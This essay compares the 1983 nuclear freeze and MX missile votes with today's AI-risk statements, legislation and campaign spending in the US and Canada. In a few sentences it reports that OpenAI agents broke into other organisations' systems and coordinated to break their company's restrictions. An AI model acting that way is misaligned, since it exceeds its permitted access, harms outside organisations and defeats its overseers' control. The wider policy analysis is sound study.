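Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield and their allies in the House introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. Reagan replied that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would lock in its advantage. He preferred a rival resolution that called for both sides to cut their forces to equal levels before freezing them. That August, the House voted 204 to 202 for a text closer to Reagan's position.

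### What the House passed

The May 1983 resolution couldn't bind anyone unless the Senate also passed it and Reagan signed it. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the Senate was unlikely to pass it and that Reagan would almost certainly veto it. Even if it had become law, it would only have set objectives for talks that the president conducts.

According to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*, members spent much of the 42 hours of debate arguing over whether the text was meant to be binding. Bob Michel, the Republican leader, compared supporting it to hugging fifty pounds of jello. Paul Simon, a Democrat who wanted the House to get on with other business, called it "basically a message to the president".

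Opponents couldn't defeat the resolution, so they amended it. In March the House had voted 226 to 195 against exempting the MX and other new weapons from the proposed freeze (NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*). But just before the final vote, it adopted an amendment 221 to 203 from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, that would end any freeze if reductions didn't follow within a specified period.

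Another clause mattered more for the MX. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. No agreement was close, so a member could vote for the freeze and still want to build the MX in the meantime.

Both sides claimed victory. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment but called the rest of the resolution ambiguous and inconsistent, and refused to support it.

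### How the MX got its money

Five months earlier, the House had voted 245 to 176 to delete all $988 million for the MX from a defence bill (Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982)). The missile's main problem was where to base it. A congressman who worked closely on the later compromise, apparently Les Aspin of Wisconsin, told WGBH in 1987 that the government had gone through 34 basing plans. People had begun to doubt that anyone knew what they were doing.

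Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. In April 1983 it proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small mobile missile with one warhead, and pursuing arms control. The arms control expert Steven Miller, writing for the Belfer Center, called the proposal "a shrewdly crafted political package" that would appeal to several groups.

The military case for the commission's plan was weaker. The Pentagon had wanted a new missile because Soviet weapons could destroy the old ones in their silos, but the commission proposed putting the new missile in the same silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) quotes the defence secretary and the Air Force chief of staff objecting to this arrangement two years earlier.

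The package needed Democratic votes. Aspin, Norman Dicks and Al Gore led a group of moderates who got Reagan to promise in writing to seriously seek arms control. Press clippings in the Reagan Library (2024) report that 91 Democrats joined 148 Republicans in voting for the money on 24 May. The Senate agreed the next day, 59 to 39.

### Members who supported both

Nobody seems to have published an exact count of the members who voted for both the freeze and the missile, but there were at least 82. The House has 435 seats, and 278 members voted for the freeze, so 157 did not. Even if all 157 voted for the missile, the other 82 of its 239 votes came from freeze supporters. The true figure is higher by one for each of the 157 who didn't vote for the missile. There were probably few of them, so it may be around 90 or 100.

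Enough members voted for both the freeze resolution and the missile to decide the result. If 27 of them had voted against the missile, it would have lost 212 to 213.

The freeze vote still helped predict the missile vote. About a third of freeze supporters voted for the MX, compared with nearly all freeze opponents if the estimate above is right. But the first vote may not have influenced the second, since members who disliked new nuclear weapons already had reason to vote for the freeze and against the MX.

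The best-recorded reasons for supporting the missile come from leading Democrats. Jim Wright, the majority leader, thought the party's leaders would have been mistaken to take a partisan stance and appear to obstruct the country's defence. Aspin argued that once Reagan had his missile, he would have to get an arms control agreement, and Democrats could "hold him accountable" if he didn't.

The congressman interviewed by WGBH saw the missile mainly as a bargaining chip. For years the Soviet Union had refused to reduce its SS-18s, large, accurate missiles with ten warheads, and he thought it would do so only in exchange for something comparable. This argument is compatible with the freeze, which called for both countries to stop together.

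Many Democrats still felt their colleagues had let them down. In June, 112 of them signed a petition for a party meeting, where they asked why the leadership had sided with Reagan. At a rally the same day, Kennedy said any Democrat who thought a vote for the MX could buy peace should be ashamed.

### Evidence that the freeze vote was cheap

A freeze vote in 1983 was an attractive way for members of Congress to take a position, because three quarters of the public liked the idea and members gave up nothing by voting for the resolution. Events at the end of that year support this reading. In December the freeze campaign decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing nuclear warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too. According to the National Academies, members could no longer both support the freeze and vote for the MX missile,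 as some had done in the spring, so the freeze lost supporters in Congress.

Senators also looked for votes that committed them to little. On 31 October 1983 Kennedy forced a vote on the freeze, mainly to get every senator on record before an election year. The Senate set it aside by 58 to 40. Supporters of the build-down, an alternative that would retire two old warheads for each new one, then offered an amendment so that senators who had just opposed the freeze could vote for some kind of arms control. The Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep that amendment under consideration, on condition that its sponsors immediately withdraw it.

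The Federation of American Scientists had drafted an amendment to suspend test flights of new multiple-warhead missiles if the Soviet Union did the same. According to the federation's *Saga of the MIRV Flight-Test Ban*, opponents of the MX missile asked the group to wait until after the July vote on the MX, because wavering members might use a vote for the amendment as an excuse not to vote against the missile. The freeze resolution may have given some members the same excuse in May, although nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

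### What the movement may have won elsewhere

The movement may have had more influence on the negotiations. In December 1982 the Congressional Research Service (1982) judged that new political forces appeared to have played a significant part in moving the administration from studying arms control to negotiating. Its first example is Reagan's November 1981 offer to cancel new missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. The American freeze campaign was still small then, and the Federation of American Scientists thought the offer was meant to placate the European peace movement. There is a stronger case that the American campaign influenced the talks on long-range weapons. Reagan announced them on 31 May 1982, less than three months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, and promised at the same time not to undercut SALT II.

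*The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) also credits the movement with the December 1982 vote against the MX, which it calls the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The congressman interviewed by WGBH named the freeze as one cause of the vote, along with the confusion over basing. But the House reversed itself in May 1983, after elections in which freeze supporters claimed to have gained seats.

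Perhaps the best evidence of the movement's influence is that Reagan had to offer concessions on arms control to get his missile. The Federation of American Scientists despised the Scowcroft package, but attributed its attention to arms control partly to the freeze's popularity in opinion polls. Some of the concessions had substance. By October 1983 the administration had added a version of the build-down to its negotiating position. A letter to Scowcroft that September, in another file at the Reagan Library (2024), credits Reagan with significant changes to his original proposal and lists more flexibility for his negotiators as one result.

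Support for the MX then weakened as Democrats began to doubt that Reagan was keeping his side of the bargain. In June 1983 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, wrote that the United States would go ahead with the missile unless the Soviet Union gave up its 818 medium and heavy land-based missiles. Officials admitted the wording was unfortunate. Senator William Cohen, a Republican who had backed the MX in May, called the terms impractical and said he would stop voting for the missile. The table shows six of the House votes on the MX, drawn from Voteview, press reports and Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984).

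| House vote | For the MX | Against the MX | Democrats for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982, deleting the money | 176 | 245 | Not known |
| May 1983, flight tests and basing | 239 | 186 | 91 |
| July 1983, first production | 220 | 207 | Not known |
| November 1983, attempt to stop funding | 217 | 208 | Not known |
| May 1984, attempt to stop funding | 218 | 212 | 72 |
| March 1985, 21 more missiles | 219 | 213 | 61 |

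The margin fell from 53 votes to 13 in two months, although the July vote was about production, a bigger step than testing. Some members changed sides more than once. Wright supported the missile in May 1983 but voted to stop it that November and again in May 1984. Of the 116 Southern members whom Southern Changes lists, six switched to supporting the MX between the November and May 1984 votes, and five switched to opposing it. Gore supported it both times.

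The opponents lost all the later votes in the table, but they won some limits in other votes. In July 1983, within a day of approving production, the House cut the number of missiles from 27 to 21, according to a clipping at the Reagan Library. After a couple of years of close votes, both sides agreed to stop at 50 missiles. The Scowcroft Commission had recommended 100, so the limit kept 500 warheads out of the silos (50 missiles with 10 warheads each). Zwart (2012) writes that an early plan was for 200 missiles, and attributes the reduction especially to the struggle with opponents in Congress. Zwart also mentions rivalry between the armed services, competition for money and changing nuclear strategy, so the freeze movement deserves only part of the credit.

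The May vote probably mattered more than the later ones. Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, warned his colleagues at the time that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching that stage. The fifty missiles were a compromise on a programme that the House had refused to fund in December 1982.

Supporters of the weapons also claim credit for the arms control that followed. The congressman interviewed by WGBH argued that the 1987 agreement to remove medium-range missiles from Europe was possible only because the United States had first deployed its own, despite protests. If he is right, public pressure helped start the talks, but the agreement depended on a deployment that the protesters had failed to stop.

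The resolution changed very little, but the movement behind it had made arms control popular enough that Reagan had to make concessions on it to win votes. The two readings are compatible, since a member could support the freeze because it was an easy vote and then use the freeze's popularity to demand something from the president.

### How far the case applies to AI

The freeze resembled AI-risk statements in several ways. It concerned a catastrophe that had not happened and that threatened everyone, and experts who accepted the danger disagreed about the remedy. It also depended on a rival state, so opponents could say that restraint would leave the country behind. Soviet leaders made the freeze harder to defend by endorsing one themselves, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the movement.

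Because a worldwide ban on superintelligence needs an international agreement, legislators who have signed on to the idea can still support national AI development until other countries agree to stop, just as freeze supporters voted for the MX missile.

ControlAI has no public movement comparable to the freeze's. ControlAI's supporters sent legislators about 10,000 emails, while the freeze had campaigns in two thirds of congressional districts and had won 25 ballot measures. If about a third of the legislators who supported the freeze could vote for the missile despite that pressure, legislators who sign an AI statement with few voters watching should find it easier to vote against it later.

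Opponents of the MX also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack. The missile needed new public money every year, so opponents got repeated votes on it, could bargain over the number built, and could stop it if just one chamber refused the money. AI companies mostly raise their own money and can continue without a vote, so AI campaigners have to get a new law through the whole legislature.

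## Votes and bills on AI in the United States and Canada

In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that also cut the clean energy tax credits. This gave people who want AI regulated a rare chance to win by blocking a measure. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It is probably the best-known vote on AI in Congress, but it is very weak evidence of how many senators fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

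### The coalition against the moratorium

The moratorium came from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers also backed it. According to Inside Privacy, legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it.

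Most of these opponents had state laws or powers of their own to defend. Axios (2025) reports that Republican senators objected because their states already had AI rules they valued and because the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She also hoped for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI, which is close to the opposite of what ControlAI wants.

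A senator could have voted to protect a state's deepfake law while thinking superintelligence was science fiction. Fear of superintelligence could also have led a senator to prefer a single federal law to fifty different state laws, although that would have been risky when no federal law was expected soon.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, changed course twice in the final days. She opposed the moratorium at first, partly because it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She then agreed with Cruz on a version that would last five years and exempt some of those laws. About a day later, during the overnight session, she abandoned the agreement and, with Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. She seems to have wanted to protect the same things throughout, so it may be a mistake to count her two changes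 of public position as conversions.

Cruz then gave up and voted to remove his own provision. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that the only no vote came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill. The Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so they needed just four Republicans for a majority, and 52 voted with them. The true number of Republican opponents could have been anywhere from four to 52, because once the moratorium was bound to lose, nobody gained anything by defending it.

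Six weeks earlier, 215 House Republicans had voted for the same budget bill with the moratorium in it. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no. The House passed the moratorium as part of the president's main bill. It lost its support in the Senate as soon as senators had to vote on it separately, which never happened with the clean energy tax credits.

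### What Congress did next

Blackburn apparently went further that autumn by cosponsoring a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced AI for federal testing and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, one of whom, almost certainly Blackburn, sits on the Commerce Committee.

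Each state has two senators, so at most five senators, including Hawley, had sponsored or cosponsored this bill, while 99 had voted to let states keep their AI laws. Comparing these numbers exaggerates the difference in support, since senators who don't cosponsor a bill may still favour it. Hawley's bill also went to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz decides which bills get a hearing.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws kept trying. In late 2025, Republican leaders considered adding an override to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea before a vote. President Trump then signed an order telling officials to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft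 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill would set uniform national standards requiring large developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks.

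A vote on the FRONTIER Act would be even harder to interpret than the vote on the moratorium. A legislator who fears catastrophe might vote yes to get national audits, or no because the bill could displace stronger state laws.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state laws on the most powerful AI systems. All three require the largest developers to explain publicly how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, but none of the three laws bans any kind of AI.

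The New York and California bills passed by wide margins, so an earlier signature could do little to predict how a legislator voted. The votes of state legislators who opposed the federal moratorium would also be weak evidence of concern about extinction, because these legislators were defending their right to make laws and could have supported the RAISE Act for that reason alone.

Governors were a bigger obstacle than legislators. In 2024 both chambers in California passed SB 1047, which would have made developers guard against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Persuading more legislators would have saved the bill only if they were also willing to override the veto. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that weakened it.

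Ro Khanna, a California congressman, was one of eight Democrats who urged Governor Newsom to veto California's SB 1047. By September 2026 he was calling for an urgent agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have disliked only the details of the bill. A public statement signed in 2024 could have shown which explanation is right.

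### Ted Lieu and the public statements

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has the longest record of any AI-risk signatory in Congress. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than three years later, he was promoting a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). He had also privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a select committee on AI.

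Lieu's position has lasted, and he has acted on it. But the statement explains little of this, because he has a computer science degree and had introduced a House resolution on AI, written by ChatGPT at his request, four months before he signed. This is a selection effect, in which the statement identified someone who was going to work on AI anyway. That would still be useful to a campaigner looking for a sponsor.

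His partner on the kill-switch bill, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, describes the problem very differently. The two could work together on the bill without agreeing on how likely a kill switch is to be needed. Moran wrote in September 2026 that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

A second public statement followed in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked people to support a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. This was a much stronger request than the 2023 sentence. Signatories ranged from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

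In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. The findings in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe, including the 2025 statement, which the bill's supporters pointed to.

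### A week of alarm in September 2026

Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Congress was barely paying attention to AI safety on 4 September 2026, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, and Irwin wrote that members of Congress were occupied with other matters.

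A week later, dozens of members were calling for urgent action. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. The members who responded were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, and they proposed many different laws. Coxon's post appeared on the day Alex Sobel introduced his superintelligence bill in the Commons, three days before the British letter to Andy Burnham, so it may also have influenced some of the letter's signatories.

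Members quickly changed what they said about AI without needing individual briefings, but leaders were slower. The House had only four more days in session before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won.

One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee because it would be a waste of time for their own staff to learn about AI when a committee could do it for them. A respected colleague on that committee would probably persuade a member like this more than another meeting with campaigners would.

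Sanders tried a method closer to ControlAI's. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a bipartisan session on 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated one of the summer's break-ins. The briefing took place, and a week later Sanders published a bill that went much further than most of his colleagues were ready to go.

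### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

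*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. It includes AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, so it could apply to a system that only equals people. It also includes AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition separately covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

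The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection has some force, because when Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they described OpenAI agents that had coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to stop such systems, but a legislator who wants to prevent superintelligence and keep today's chatbots has a reasonable excuse not to cosponsor it.

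Some allies were reluctant to back the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but asked for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban, but judges that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

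The bill had no number at its launch, and neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call named a supporter in Congress besides its two sponsors. By March, however, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, equal to about one in six of the 535 voting members of Congress (ControlAI, 2026).

The comparison doesn't show that the briefings failed. ControlAI counts the offices it briefed, presumably because it often met staff, but doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether Sanders's and Casar's were included. More members may have cosponsored the bill after its launch, and some offices may have backed a milder proposal. But if half of the briefed offices had committed to a ban, as the British signing rate might suggest, a bill to ban superintelligence should have started with about 45 supporters.

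ControlAI also reports that its tools helped more than 30,000 people send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, or about five per person. An office that receives five messages from one constituent will probably not treat them as coming from five worried voters.

Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce theirs, they will have to sign up every cosponsor again, which will be a simple test of whether support lasted.

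### Canada

In early 2026, ControlAI had one employee in Canada and one in Germany. In two months, the number of lawmakers they had briefed across both countries rose from about 50 to more than 100. ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI's founder and a colleague testified, as did Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction.

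Members can attend a hearing without taking a side. ControlAI is assessing its own influence when it claims credit, and the committee might have looked into the subject anyway.

ControlAI's Canadian statement is stronger than the British one. Its signatories call protection from superintelligence a national security priority and ask Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

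| Group | Named parliamentary signatories |
|---|---|
| Liberal MPs | Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson, Steven Guilbeault |
| Conservative MPs | William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall, Arnold Viersen |
| Bloc Québécois | Martin Champoux, on behalf of the party's MPs |
| Independent MP | Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay |
| Senators | Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate, Paulette Senior, Judy A. White, Jim Quinn, Mary Jane McCallum |

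Nine MPs appear by name. Including everyone Champoux signed for, the total is nearly 30, or about 8% of the 343 in the House of Commons. Most of that total comes from one party's decision, much as Plaid Cymru and the Greens enlarged the British list. A party that signs as a bloc may keep its position longer than individual signatories would, because its members won't have to defy their whips to honour it. But one successful meeting could have added all of them to the list.

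The three Liberals are all former cabinet ministers, who know how the government works and are now free to sign. But the Canadian campaign has the same problem as the British one, because only the current ministers could act on the statement.

Canada has no AI law comparable to those in California or New York. The last government's attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The statement doesn't call for a replacement. The government conducts treaty negotiations, so ministers could meet all the signatories' requests or ignore them without a vote, and MPs would never have to choose between the statement and their party.

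### Campaign money

American legislators also have to consider who will spend money against them. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs) that can spend unlimited sums on elections, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. The network supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

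Safety campaigners also had money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, and other groups attacked candidates they saw as close to the industry. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million of spending by the industry's opponents and $27.9 million on the industry's side, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. A different tracker puts the total at $79 million, compared with Gage's $72.3 million.

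The most direct attempt to punish a legislator was in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Other legislators could still take Bores's loss as a warning, though the industry's money may not have decided the race.

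*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the AI industry's PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### The November midterms

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and most of the results in races with AI money followed the party swing.

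| Race | Industry side | Safety side or industry critics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None known | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th, House | Backed Jared Moskowitz (D) | Backed Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st, House | Backed Aaron Flint (R) | Opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st, House | Backed Laurie Buckhout (R) | Opposed Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
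| California 11th, House | None known | Backed Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| California 34th, House | None known | Opposed Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

Florida's 25th district is especially informative because the two networks backed opposite sides there. The industry's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican. All four Democrats Gage lists as backed by Public First won, but only one of its five Republicans did. These candidates had the same donors and presumably similar messages about AI, so party is the obvious explanation for the difference.

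All 11 candidates the groups attacked lost. Nearly all were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Two of the Republicans, Juan Ciscomani and Rob Bresnahan, had signed the 2025 letter defending energy tax credits. The wave can't explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, but one race isn't enough to establish the cause.

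Two other results suggest that legislators could support AI regulation and still win elections or get industry backing. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress. Susan Collins of Maine lost, but a pro-AI group spent $810,000 trying to re-elect her even though she had helped to remove the moratorium in 2025.

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the answers could reflect concern about electricity bills as easily as fear of superintelligence. People can also name an issue as a major factor and still vote for the party they always support. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.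 A legislator seeking votes would do better to oppose a local data centre than to sign a statement about extinction.

Hashim nevertheless expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and federal approval for the most powerful models. The morning after the election, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republicans in the House, so the bill would probably still need Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign. If members expect a veto instead, some who demanded urgent action in September can vote for the bill without expecting it to become law.
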